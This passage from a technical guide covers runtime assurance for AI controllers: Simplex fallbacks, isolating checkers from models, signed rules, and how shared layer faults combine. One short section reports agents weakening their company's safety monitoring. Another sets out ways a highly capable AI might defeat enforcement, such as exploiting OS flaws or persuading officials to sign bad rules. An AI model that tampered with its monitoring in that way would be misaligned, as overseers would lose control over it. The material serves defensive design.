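The 11.7 metres is measured from the shuttle's present position. A sensor reading may be 0.1 seconds old, so the distance it reports must be at least 12.5 metres. The rule checker's earlier figure of 12 metres assumed a constant speed. The 12.5-metre figure assumes that the obstacle stays still. A pedestrian walking toward the shuttle at 1.5 m/s would close the gap by another 3.7 metres before the shuttle stopped.

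Starting the fallback can take time too. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* tested a vehicle that runs its driving software on a remote computer and falls back to its own. Switching directly to the local software took 96 milliseconds on average, during which the vehicle would travel almost 0.8 metres. The switch was significantly faster when the local software was already running at a low rate.

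### What engineers verify in advance

Later versions of Simplex differ mainly in how much engineers must prove before the system runs.

| Variant | Verified in advance | Work during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Simplex | The fallback, its recoverable region and the switch | Predict the next state and check that it is recoverable |
| Barrier-based Simplex | The fallback, by means of a barrier function | Evaluate a short formula |
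| Context-dependent regions | One or more fallbacks, under many ranges of conditions | Select the regions that fit the present conditions |
| Recovery deadlines | Fallbacks that return the system to normal in time | Choose among the fallbacks |
| Black-Box Simplex | The switch and one safe starting plan | Check a complete escape plan for each command |

All five also need an accurate description of how the system moves.

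Neural Simplex keeps Sha's division of work but retrains the model while the fallback is in control. The model still proposes commands, which are not carried out, and the training penalises those that would have triggered the switch. Phan and colleagues ran a simulated rover through a field of obstacles from 10,000 random starting points, and the fallback took over in 456 runs. They then tested the model alone from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it would have triggered the switch in 100 runs and reached its target in 865. After retraining, it would have triggered the switch in 8 runs and reached its target in 970. Retraining cannot weaken the safety claim, which depends on the fallback and the switch, but test results from before retraining no longer apply to the model.

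Barrier-based Simplex uses a function h, like the one in a control barrier function, that is positive only where the fallback can keep the system safe. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applies it to the voltage from solar panels in a small local power network. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the switch estimates h one step ahead and subtracts the largest possible error in the estimate. The fallback takes over if the result is zero or less, or if the system is too close to the edge of its operating range for the error bound to hold.

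To test whether the switching rule was too cautious, Damare and colleagues connected a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the switch acted at an average of 0.4921 kilovolts, just below the limit of 0.4944 and about three steps before a violation. Switching late helps here because the neural controller settled the voltage in 68 milliseconds, while the fallback needed 102. The proof assumes exact equations, but *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* extends the method to approximate equations with a known error bound.

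### When the proof meets a real robot

A recoverable region can also depend on conditions. A vehicle that has drifted from its path may recover easily on a straight road but not on a sharp bend. If engineers use one region for the whole route, that region has to suit the sharpest bend, and the fallback will intervene unnecessarily elsewhere.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues addressed this for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). They calculated a separate safe region for each range of path curvature, which took about 100 minutes of computing for each fallback setting. During the drive, the switch uses only the regions for the curvature the robot is about to meet. They also combined a slower fallback, which can recover from larger errors, with a faster one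 that takes over once the error has shrunk.

They tested the design by reversing the model's steering. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one 0.05-second step ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. The results were much worse in a simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and worse still on the physical robot.

| Steps predicted ahead | Farthest from the path, realistic simulation | Farthest from the path, physical robot |
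|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The proof was correct for its equations, but those equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Jäger and colleagues compensated by predicting further ahead, and chose how far by experiment. The physical robot's safety therefore rests on fairly few tests, with five to ten faults for each setting and curve. In a final trial on an urban track, with a learned controller and 12 steps of prediction, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres in all three runs. The switch took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst, in a 50-millisecond cycle.

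*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) adds a deadline for the fallback, which must return the system to its normal operating region within a fixed time without leaving a larger safe region on the way. The deadline matters when a fallback can work only briefly, as on a drone with a small reserve battery. The method produces several fallbacks and a rule for switching between them within a resource limit.

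### When nobody can verify the fallback either

Sometimes the only good fallback is itself too complex to verify, such as a neural network that steers several aircraft away from one another. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, handle this case by checking each escape plan just before the system might need it:

1. The model proposes its next command.
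2. An unverified planner extends the command into a complete plan that ends in something the system can safely do forever, such as standing still.
3. The switch simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the switch stores it and carries out the first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the switch continues with the last plan it stored.

The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one, even if both controllers are faulty.

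Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16 fighters whose paths crossed. The fallback used neural networks based on ACAS Xu, which its designers had tested mostly on pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, well inside the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. It also kept 15 aircraft far enough apart, but by a margin of only half a foot. With four aircraft, the networks alone were also safe, but they caused much larger detours than Black-Box Simplex.

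This requires more computing during operation. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so one processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn could cover only about 7 seconds of each aircraft's flight in the 2 seconds between decisions. A late check would not endanger the aircraft, because they would follow the stored plan, but the model would lose control more often.

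The test was also easier than driving on a street because the system controlled every aircraft. The shuttle cannot control pedestrians, so its plan has to be safe whatever they do. Braking to a stop is one of the few plans that engineers could show meets this requirement.

Every variant needs a verified switch. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) presents a general Simplex design with a safety proof, which applies to engineers' own systems once they fill in the details. Verification doesn't help if the switch has wrong information about the road, so Perception Simplex and Bansal and colleagues' Synergistic Simplex apply the same idea to perception.

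### Return control without rapid switching

In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stayed off until a person turned it back on. With that rule, one false alarm would end the shuttle's journey. But if the model gets control back as soon as the switching rule allows, the two controllers can alternate rapidly.

Suppose the fallback takes over 11.7 metres from a parked car and begins to brake. When the shuttle has slowed to about 2.7 m/s, the rule allows the model to drive again, because a slow vehicle needs little room to stop. The model accelerates toward the car until the shuttle no longer meets the rule, and the fallback brakes again. Passengers would feel a series of jolts, and a driver behind could easily misjudge what the shuttle was doing.

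The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means making the condition for returning control to the model stricter than the condition for taking it away. At top speed, Phan and colleagues' rover brakes if the next step would bring it within 0.41 metres of an obstacle, but the model regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. Another method is to simulate the next few seconds with the model in control and return control only if the simulation doesn't trigger the switch. Jäger and colleagues found that the exact amount of hysteresis made no systematic difference to their robot. The amount doesn't affect the safety proof either, because the switch can always take control back.

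With a margin of 5 metres, the shuttle would stop about 1.3 metres from the parked car and stay there. This ends the jolting, but the shuttle could wait all day. Designers therefore need a separate way to get it moving again, such as letting the model steer around the car at no more than 2 m/s. They should also limit the number of recovery attempts. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a framework for trustworthy robots, recommends such a limit because repeated automatic recoveries cause wear, delay and extra work for people.

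Software agents involve the same trade-off between returning control too early and too late. *SCOPE-DT* (2026) describes a way to withdraw authority from AI agents after an incident and restore it later. The agents work with digital twins, computer models kept in sync with real equipment. The evaluation covered 4,644 cases for each method.

| Method | Authority restored too early | Average delay after it was safe |
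|---|---|---|
| Suspend everything | 0% | 29.0 s |
| Re-evaluate every policy | 5.2% | 7.4 s |
| Isolate a fixed local group | 10.6% | 7.2 s |
| SCOPE-DT | 0.9% | 4.2 s |

The restoration times came from models of how each method would behave, so the figures are better evidence of the trade-off than of which method is best.

### What ASTM F3269 asks for

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), or F3269, applies this approach to unmanned aircraft. It covers functions that manufacturers cannot certify in the usual way, including those that use machine learning. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021), who worked on its revision, discuss the reasoning behind it in *ASTM F3269*.

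The standard distinguishes an outer limit from an earlier trigger. If the aircraft crosses the outer limit, the safety system has failed, whatever the model did. Designers have to set the trigger early enough for the fallback to act before the aircraft crosses that limit. For the shuttle, the outer limit is contact with an obstacle, and the trigger is the 11.7 metres.

Designers following the standard are also expected to work out the system's *coverage*. In every condition where the model will operate, there must be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that designers have to fill any gap with a new monitor or fallback, or forbid the model to operate there. The shuttle's forward range sensor would leave a gap at junctions, where a cyclist could approach from the side. The company would need side sensors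 or a route without those junctions.

The monitor, switch and fallback must meet the assurance level required for the model's function. If a flight function requires Level A, all three must reach Level A, even though the model has no rating. The fallback may fly less efficiently than the model, but it has to be safe everywhere the model is allowed to fly. If monitors recommend different responses, designers must set priorities so that the switch receives a single instruction.

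The 2017 edition of F3269 advises designers to keep false triggers to a minimum and to treat repeated takeovers in one flight as a possible sign that the complex function is not working properly. The standard does not explain how to calculate the trigger for a particular aircraft.

Under the standard, a person can fill either role. Its first worked example is a system that keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2022) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds before its automatic collision avoidance system pulled it up. In this case, the pilot was the unverified controller and the software was the fallback.

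### When stopping is unsafe or the harm is done

Braking is a good fallback for the shuttle on most of its route, but many systems need a different one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, points out that a legged robot may fall if it freezes mid-stride. A robot supporting a patient has to keep supporting them. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of fixed-wing aircraft could fly in circles that don't cross while people decide what to do.

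The problem is harder for an insulin pump because its strongest fallback is to shut off, which cannot remove insulin the patient has already received. The switch has to act before a dose that would push blood sugar too low, even if it is normal at the time. Phan and colleagues simulated this with a deliberately undertrained controller. Before each dose, the switch predicted whether blood sugar would stay above 4 mmol/L if the pump then shut off. Tested without the switch, the controller proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 runs before retraining and in none afterward.

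Industrial plants can also run out of time to recover even when every protection works as designed. *RISK* (2026) looks for attacks that leave a plant "too late to recover", meaning that when the alarm sounds, the recovery procedure can no longer restore normal operation without breaking a limit. The plant may still have an emergency shutdown, which is a separate and more drastic fallback.

A better fallback makes more states recoverable. *RESCUE* (2026) examined 66 failures of a learned robot controller at handling objects. Only 14 had a point from which the robot could have met the recovery criterion by carrying on. A scripted recovery move raised that number to 33. Among those of the 14 failures in which the robot dropped the object, the last such point came a median of 34 steps before the drop, so a monitor that watches for dropped objects would be far too late.

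### Degraded service and rollback

Between normal operation and a full stop, designers can let the system continue with reduced abilities. The shuttle might have these options.

| Situation | Response | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images look unfamiliar | Slow to 4 m/s | Working cameras and range sensor |
| A camera fails | Continue to the next stop at 2 m/s | Working range sensor, and no junction or crossing on the way |
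| No acceptable command | Brake to a stop | Not being on a railway crossing |
| A fault on a railway crossing | Follow the mapped lane off the tracks at 2 m/s, then stop | Room on the far side |
| Unable to continue after stopping | Ask a remote operator | A network connection and a free operator |

At 2 m/s, the shuttle can stop in 1.1 metres, so a simple range sensor can protect it from more of the hazards ahead. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against treating a degraded mode as normal operation with worse performance. Each mode needs its own explicit limits, like those in the last column.

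The last resort may also have weaker evidence to support it. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that checks each recovery manoeuvre before using it. If none passes, the car brakes, even though the braking has not passed the same check. This is reasonable when nothing better is available, but a safety case should not give the braking as much credit as a checked manoeuvre.

Reaching a safe state doesn't complete the task, as the missed checkpoints in Tsai and Hariri's driving tests showed. *Physical AI* distinguishes between removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions for the task, and resuming the task.

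Unlike vehicles, software agents can use *rollback*, which restores an earlier saved state. If the payment agent fails halfway through a batch, a program can delete its drafts and restore the company's records, but it cannot take back a transfer the bank has completed. The company can ask for the money back, but the recipient may refuse. The agent should therefore finish all its reversible work before making any transfers.

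Even reversible work can become hard to undo if staff edit the records after the agent starts, because restoring the old copy would erase their changes too. It would be safer for the agent to work on a separate copy and for a program to merge the results only when the job is complete.

### Human takeover

A person can deal with situations that no designer foresaw, but needs time to understand them. *Physical AI* requires a limit on the handover delay, and a safe way for the robot to wait if the delay could exceed its safety margin. If a remote operator needed 10 seconds to understand the situation, the shuttle would travel 80 metres at full speed. The operator therefore cannot be the fallback for a pedestrian in the road, and the shuttle has to stop before asking for help.

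A pilot on board can respond sooner. In one example in F3269, a learning autopilot has an automatic fallback, and the pilot is a second fallback who can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. This works for one pilot in one aircraft, but a remote operator usually supports many vehicles, on the assumption that only a few will need help at a time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights across the city, where Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), many of them stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and tow truck operators said they spent hours removing them. Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles and called Waymo's chief executive to have them moved.

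The cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, a backlog formed, and some cars waited in already congested streets. Waymo paused its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

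Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and says they worked in smaller outages. The same arithmetic would apply to the shuttles. Suppose a company runs 100 of them, each asks for help once every five hours, and an operator needs one minute to answer. That makes 20 minutes of work an hour, so two operators would normally be enough. But if a power cut makes all 100 shuttles ask at once, the last one waits 50 minutes for an answer. To answer them all within two minutes, the company would need 50 operators.

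A fallback therefore has to be large enough for everyone who might need it at once, and average demand is a poor guide to that. Few companies would pay 50 operators to wait for a power cut. It seems better to have each shuttle do something safe if no operator answers within 30 seconds, such as pulling over at the next clear kerb. A company could also let one operator answer the same question for every shuttle in an area, or run no more shuttles than its operators could handle in an emergency.

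Waymo's own remedy is to give its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should shorten the queue and is probably right for a situation the cars had already handled thousands of times. But it also removes some human checks when conditions are unusual, so Waymo needs good evidence that the cars' unconfirmed choices are safe.

Self-driving experts told reporters they suspected another cause, a loss of mobile phone service that cut the cars off from remote staff. Waymo didn't mention this in its account or give the number of requests or the waiting times. If the network did fail, extra staff would not have helped the cars that had lost contact. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. A drill for the shuttles should have the whole fleet ask for help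 at once, first with the network on and then with it off.

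## Keep the model from bypassing or disturbing the other layers

A verified checker and fallback protect the shuttle only if every command passes through them, nothing alters them and they run on time. The model often shares a computer with them, so designers have to show that it cannot skip, change or delay the other layers, whether through a bug, an attack or the model's own planning.

### Anderson's three conditions

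The classic treatment of this problem is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson assumed that one of those people was hostile and could run any program. He proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism that does the checking must always be invoked, must be tamper-proof, and must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

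Anderson showed that the Honeywell 635, a commercial computer of the time, failed to meet the conditions for a reference monitor. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with that check switched off. If the operating system itself was the reference monitor, someone had to verify 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers had already broken into it. Any program that runs with the checks suspended becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must also be tamperproof and small enough to verify.

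Each condition gives designers of an AI system a question to ask.

| Condition | Question | Possible weakness in the shuttle | Possible weakness in the payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | Can any action take effect without passing the checker? | A diagnostic port that commands the motor directly | A saved bank login that the agent's scripts can use |
| Tamper-proof | Can the model, or anything it influences, change the checker or its rules? | A model update that can overwrite the checker's files | A rule file in a folder the agent can edit |
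| Small enough to analyse | How much code has to be right for the checker to work? | An operating system shared with the model | A large software library inside the checking program |

Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) counts manual changes as tampering too, so the second question covers changes a mechanic makes with a laptop.

AI systems probably fail the third condition most easily. The shuttle's stopping rule takes only a few lines of code. But if it runs as an ordinary program on the same Linux system as the model, an error in the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines, could let the model's software alter the rule. As Anderson pointed out, a team of testers that tries and fails to break in has not shown that the system is secure.

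The three conditions don't include speed, because a slow answer about a secret file is only an inconvenience. On the shuttle, even a correct answer is useless if it comes too late to prevent a collision.

### Separate memory, devices, privileges and time

The processor's hardware separates memory by restricting each program to its own addresses. Accelerators and network cards can write to memory directly, so they need the same restriction. Designers separate devices by assigning each one to a single program, so the model's software cannot address the brakes. The model's software should also have no privileges for actions that affect other programs, such as restarting them or changing their priority.

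Separating the layers in time requires a schedule. Under ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft software, the operating system gives each application a *partition* with its own memory and fixed slots in a repeating cycle. In a cycle of 100 milliseconds, the shuttle's model might get 80, and the checker and fallback 10 each. If the model hangs, it still loses the processor when its slot ends. However, a range reading that arrives just after the checker's slot has to wait 90 milliseconds for the next slot. The shuttle travels 0.72 metres in that time, so the stopping rule has to allow for that distance.

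A *separation kernel* is a very small operating-system core that keeps partitions apart and passes only permitted messages between them. A *type-1 hypervisor* runs directly on the hardware and gives each partition a virtual machine, which can hold a complete operating system. Anderson's panel considered virtual machines in 1972 but warned that they might restrict data sharing too much for some uses. This limit matters less for the shuttle, whose layers exchange only a few numbers. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier uses of both techniques, including the seL4 kernel in unmanned aircraft and the PikeOS system in spacecraft.

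The simplest way to separate the checker from the model is to run the checker on a second computer. Nesti and colleagues consider this unsuitable for machines with tight limits on size, weight and power. But a passenger shuttle has room for a second computer, and its checker needs very little computing power.

### How shared hardware delays a safety task

Two programs with separate memory areas may still fetch data through the same hardware. European aviation guidance calls a hardware resource an *interference channel* if using it can change a program's behavior or running time compared with when the program runs alone. Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026), in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, looked for these channels on a Raspberry Pi 4, a four-core computer. They flagged the shared cache (a small, fast store for recently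 used data), the bus and the main memory. They also flagged each core's private cache, because when the shared cache discards an item, the hardware may discard the private copy too.

*Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore* (Bechtel and Yun, 2019) describes programs that made a task on another core take more than 300 times as long, even though the task had that core to itself. Dividing the cache between the programs did not prevent the slowdown. The bottleneck was probably a small buffer inside the cache, and limiting how much memory traffic each core could generate was an effective remedy. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) describes a similar attack that slows a task up to tenfold by flooding one section of the cache.

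Those programs were written to do damage, but an ordinary language model can also slow down other software on the same computer. *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) studied the DGX Spark, a small AI computer whose main processor shares memory with the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. While the GPU generated text, typical robot tasks on the main processor, such as mapping obstacles, took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long. On a server whose GPU had its own memory, the tasks did not slow down.

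Suppose the shuttle's software needs 20 milliseconds to process a range reading and check a command. If that work takes 2.5 times as long, the shuttle travels another 0.24 metres before the check is complete, which a modest margin can absorb. If it takes 300 times as long, or 6 seconds, the shuttle travels 48 metres.

An ordinary pause command doesn't stop the model quickly enough when a safety task starts, because the GPU finishes the work it has already accepted. On this computer, one token took about 70 milliseconds, at least as long as some of the robot tasks' deadlines. Even with the pause command, the worst-affected task missed 85 percent of its deadlines. Restricting the model to a sixth of the GPU's processing units hardly helped either.

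Zhang and Ma's scheduler instead gives the GPU an allowance of memory traffic for each task:

allowance = (deadline − time the task needs alone) / delay per gigabyte of GPU traffic

If a task needs 30 of its 50 milliseconds and each gigabyte the model moves delays it by 4 milliseconds, the model can move up to 5 gigabytes without making the task late. A model with 8 billion parameters moves about 15 gigabytes for each token, so the scheduler splits that work at the boundaries between the network's layers. In every setting tested, no task missed more than 2 percent of its deadlines. That is a good result for tasks that can tolerate an occasional late answer, but if the shuttle's checker ran ten times a second, 2 percent would mean 720 late checks an hour.

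Competition for the processor is easier to fix. In *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026), a neural network that shared its core with four busy programs missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines, but giving it real-time priority solved the problem. Moving the model to an accelerator can also keep it on time. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that, under the same load, a network answered in under 11 milliseconds on a GPU but took an average of 104 on the main processor. But Zhang and Ma's results show that using the GPU can slow work on the main processor, where the shuttle's checker would probably run. Dividing a GPU between two models doesn't fully isolate them, because the parts still share a cache and memory channels. *PairSight* (2026) measured slowdowns from negligible to more than twofold, depending on what ran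 alongside.

Engineers should therefore time the checker while the model and a deliberately aggressive test program load the shared memory, and use the slowest time in the stopping rule. The true worst case may still be slower than any time they measure. Running the checker on a separate computer with its own memory removes most of these channels and is much easier to defend in an assurance case.

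### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built the single-computer version twice, each time using a hypervisor called CLARE to divide one chip into two domains. The untrusted domain runs the neural network, while the safe domain reads the safety sensors, drives the motors, and runs the monitor and a conventional fallback. CLARE can also divide the cache and reserve memory bandwidth to reduce interference between the domains.

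| | Pendulum | Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Balance a rod upright on a motor-driven arm | Drive along a 20-metre corridor without a collision |
| Untrusted domain | Linux on three cores | Linux on two cores, with a camera and Internet access |
| Safe domain | A real-time operating system on one core | A reduced Linux on two cores, with lidar and no Internet access |
| What triggers the fallback | The rod nears the limit of recovery, or the network's answer is late | An obstacle is too close |
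| What the fallback does | Rebalances the rod | Limits speed to 1.5 m/s, then 1 m/s, then stops |
| Deadline | 4 ms | 100 ms |
| Measured time, including the network | 0.29 to 3.98 ms in 10,000 samples | Within the deadline in 3,000 samples |

For the pendulum, the monitor calculates an index that is 0 when the rod is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The fallback takes over at 1, and the network regains control when the index falls to 0.1. When someone pushed the rod hard, the network began to lose control of the rod, the fallback brought it back toward balance, and the network resumed control.

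The slowest answer came only 0.02 milliseconds before the deadline. A slightly slower one would not have dropped the rod, since the monitor switches when an answer is late. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor tests only the rod's present state, although guaranteeing stability requires predicting the next one. They omitted the prediction because computing time was short and the problem never arose in their experiments.

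They drove the rover at a wall at its top speed of about 3 m/s, and the speed limits prevented a collision. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, it began to stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover wobbled along the corridor and the safe domain repeatedly cut its speed, but it reached the end without a collision. Messages between the domains added very little delay, and more than 99 percent of round trips took 10 microseconds or less.

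These tests support the division of work better than they support the isolation. The researchers simulated an attack using an input they had provided for the purpose, and they concede that it might not count as a proper cyberattack. It showed that the safe domain can limit a bad command, but nobody tried to break out of the untrusted domain or flood the shared memory. Both networks were small enough to run without an accelerator, so the interference Zhang and Ma measured barely arose. The rover's safe domain also runs Linux, which is far too large to meet Anderson's third condition. Three of the seven researchers hold shares in the company that makes CLARE.

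In the rover's design, only the safe domain is connected to the motors, and its lidar serves the same purpose as the shuttle's separate range sensor. This is the design's best feature, and it does not depend on the details of the hypervisor.

### What a software agent must not be able to change

An agent's accounts and file permissions have to prevent it from disabling or changing its controls. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents it was running had weakened the company's safety monitoring. Designers therefore shouldn't rely on an agent to leave its controls alone, even when nobody has attacked it.

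For the payment agent, four things need protection.

| Item | Why the agent must not control it | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank credentials | The agent could pay without passing the checker | In a separate payment service, which the agent can only ask to pay |
| Rule files | A €10,000 limit that the agent can edit is only a suggestion | In storage that the agent can read but not write |
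| Logs | Investigators, and the 30-day total for each payee, depend on them | On another machine that accepts new entries but no changes |
| Monitor settings | Changing a threshold can disable a check that still appears to run | Under an account that only named staff can use |

Credentials need the strictest treatment because the agent must not be able to read them, as well as not being able to change them. The payment service therefore holds the bank key, runs the rules and sends the money. It should refuse to pay if it can't reach the monitor or write to the log. Otherwise a crash in either one would let payments through unmonitored or unlogged, just as tampering would.

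Indirect access is easy to overlook. For example, an agent may be unable to edit the rule file but able to edit the script that installs that file every night. By Anderson's reasoning, that script is part of the checker, as are any other program that can change the rules and any account that can grant permissions. A person, or a program the agent can't influence, should review anything the agent has written before it becomes part of the checker.

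Separating the layers makes the rules less convenient to change. When the company wants a higher limit, an employee has to change it, and an agent that finds a mistake in the rules can only report it. Separation also doesn't address faults that the layers share, such as an incorrect supplier list that both the agent and the checker use.

### Enforcement rooted in hardware

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, propose to protect a rule checker even from an AI with "infinite intelligence" that wants a catastrophe. Their design puts the checker on a separate device between the AI and the machinery, and protects it with *digital signatures*. The owner of a secret key can sign a file, and anyone with the matching public key can detect whether the file has changed since. In a car, the design works like this:

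1. Officials write the driving rules and sign them on an offline computer. The secret key never leaves a chip in a USB device, and the design can require several people to sign.
2. When the controller starts, a security chip helps verify the operating system and then the checker. Altered software does not load.
3. The checker verifies the signature on the rules.
4. The AI sends each command to the checker, which passes it on, replaces it with a safer one or does nothing.

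Wang and colleagues offer a proof that every command reaching the machinery will be acceptable. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the system's signatures, that the AI and the machinery are on physically separate devices, that the AI attacks only through software and networks, and that people can write rules that are sufficient if the system enforces them.

The proof relies most on the third assumption, which formally states that some set of rules turns every possible command into an acceptable one, whatever state the car is in. Given that assumption, the proof shows only that the controller has loaded the signed checker and the signed rules. Wang and colleagues say that the completeness of the rules is outside their scope. The proof also takes the car's state as given, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian the sensors miss.

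Even the narrower claim that no AI could defeat the enforcement is too strong. A signature proves that software is unchanged, but the software may still contain errors. The prototype uses Linux, and an attacker who knew every flaw in a correctly signed copy might exploit one after it had loaded. Wang and colleagues argue that people can make the checker itself free of bugs, but that argument does not cover the operating system beneath it. The cryptography may not withstand "infinite intelligence" either, because nobody has proved that forging these signatures is hard, and a large quantum computer could forge the types they name. An extremely capable AI might also find it easier to persuade officials to sign a bad rule, which is not among the nine attack paths they analyse.

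The experiments were modest. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, planned routes on grids and reached the goal in 90 percent of attempts on the smallest grid and 10 percent on the largest. When the checker rejected illegal moves and prompted the model for new ones, it always succeeded. A rejected move has no consequences on a grid, but a shuttle keeps moving while the model tries again. The other tests confirmed that Linux blocked altered files from loading and kept an unauthorised program from accessing the actuators.

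Signed rules, offline keys and a separate controller are still worth using. They would make the shuttle's checker much harder to tamper with, and they help against ordinary attackers and careless updates whether or not they could stop a superintelligence.

### When attackers target the protection

In 2017, attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware, now known as Triton, on the controllers of its safety instrumented system. An attacker who controlled them could stop the plant, or leave it running with no protection while everything looked normal. The attack was discovered because some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down.

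The plant's design separated the safety equipment from the ordinary controls, but in practice the attackers could reach that equipment over a network. Staff had also left the safety controllers' physical key switch, which was meant to prevent reprogramming, in the position that allowed it.

A checker that can stop a whole fleet of shuttles is a similar target, and its update path is the obvious way to attack it. The company could require a signed update and a key turned by hand in the depot, and keep each shuttle from departing until someone has turned the key back. Designers should also expect attackers to trigger the fallback. A fleet that brakes whenever a forged message arrives would avoid collisions, but anyone who could send that message could block the city's streets.

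## Find shared faults and estimate what the layers achieve together

Isolation keeps the model from interfering with the checker and the fallback, but all three can still fail for the same reason. Suppose the shuttle's model proposes a dangerous action 0.01 times an hour, or once every 100 hours. The rule checker misses 1 percent of these proposals, and the fallback fails in 0.1 percent of the cases the checker catches. The accident rate is then

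0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

or about one accident in a year of continuous running.

Now suppose that 5 percent of the dangerous proposals come from a blind spot that the checker shares, such as a pedestrian missing from the picture that both it and the model use. The checker misses every one of these, and the rate becomes

0.01 × [0.05 + 0.95 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001)] ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

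| Shared blind spot | Checker's misses elsewhere | Accidents per hour | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 379 days |
| 5% | 1% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 69 days |
| 5% | 0.1% | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 80 days |
| 2.5% | 1% | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 117 days |

Making the checker ten times better outside the blind spot adds only 11 days between accidents, while halving the blind spot adds 48. The bound for chained contracts held whether or not failures coincided, but here one layer is supposed to succeed where another fails, so the overlap between their failures matters most.

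### Layer-of-protection analysis

Process engineers do a similar calculation, called *layer-of-protection analysis*. They take one accident scenario at a time and estimate how often the event that starts it occurs. They multiply that frequency by each protective layer's probability of failing when needed, then compare the result with a tolerable frequency.

For the pressure vessel described earlier, the starting event might be a control fault that lets the pressure rise, once in ten years. Suppose an operator fails to respond to the high-pressure alarm one time in ten, and the safety function fails one time in 150. The vessel then ruptures

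0.1 × 1/10 × 1/150 ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ times a year

or once in 15,000 years.

An analyst may count a layer only if it can stop the accident by itself, does not depend on the starting event or on another layer already counted, and can be tested and audited. An alarm that shares the control system's sensor therefore does not count when the starting event is that sensor sticking, and the estimated accident rate rises to once in 1,500 years. The alarm can still count when the starting event is a jammed valve.

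The same method shows which of the shuttle's layers deserve credit for which causes.

| Cause of the danger | Rule checker | Emergency brake with its own range sensor |
|---|---|---|
| A bad plan based on a correct picture | Credit | Credit for solid objects straight ahead |
| A pedestrian ahead, missing from the picture | None | Credit |
| A cyclist from the side, missing from the picture | None | None |
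| Worn brakes | None | None |

A single miss rate for the checker would average over these rows and hide the ones where it does nothing.

### Twenty-seven programs and a rocket

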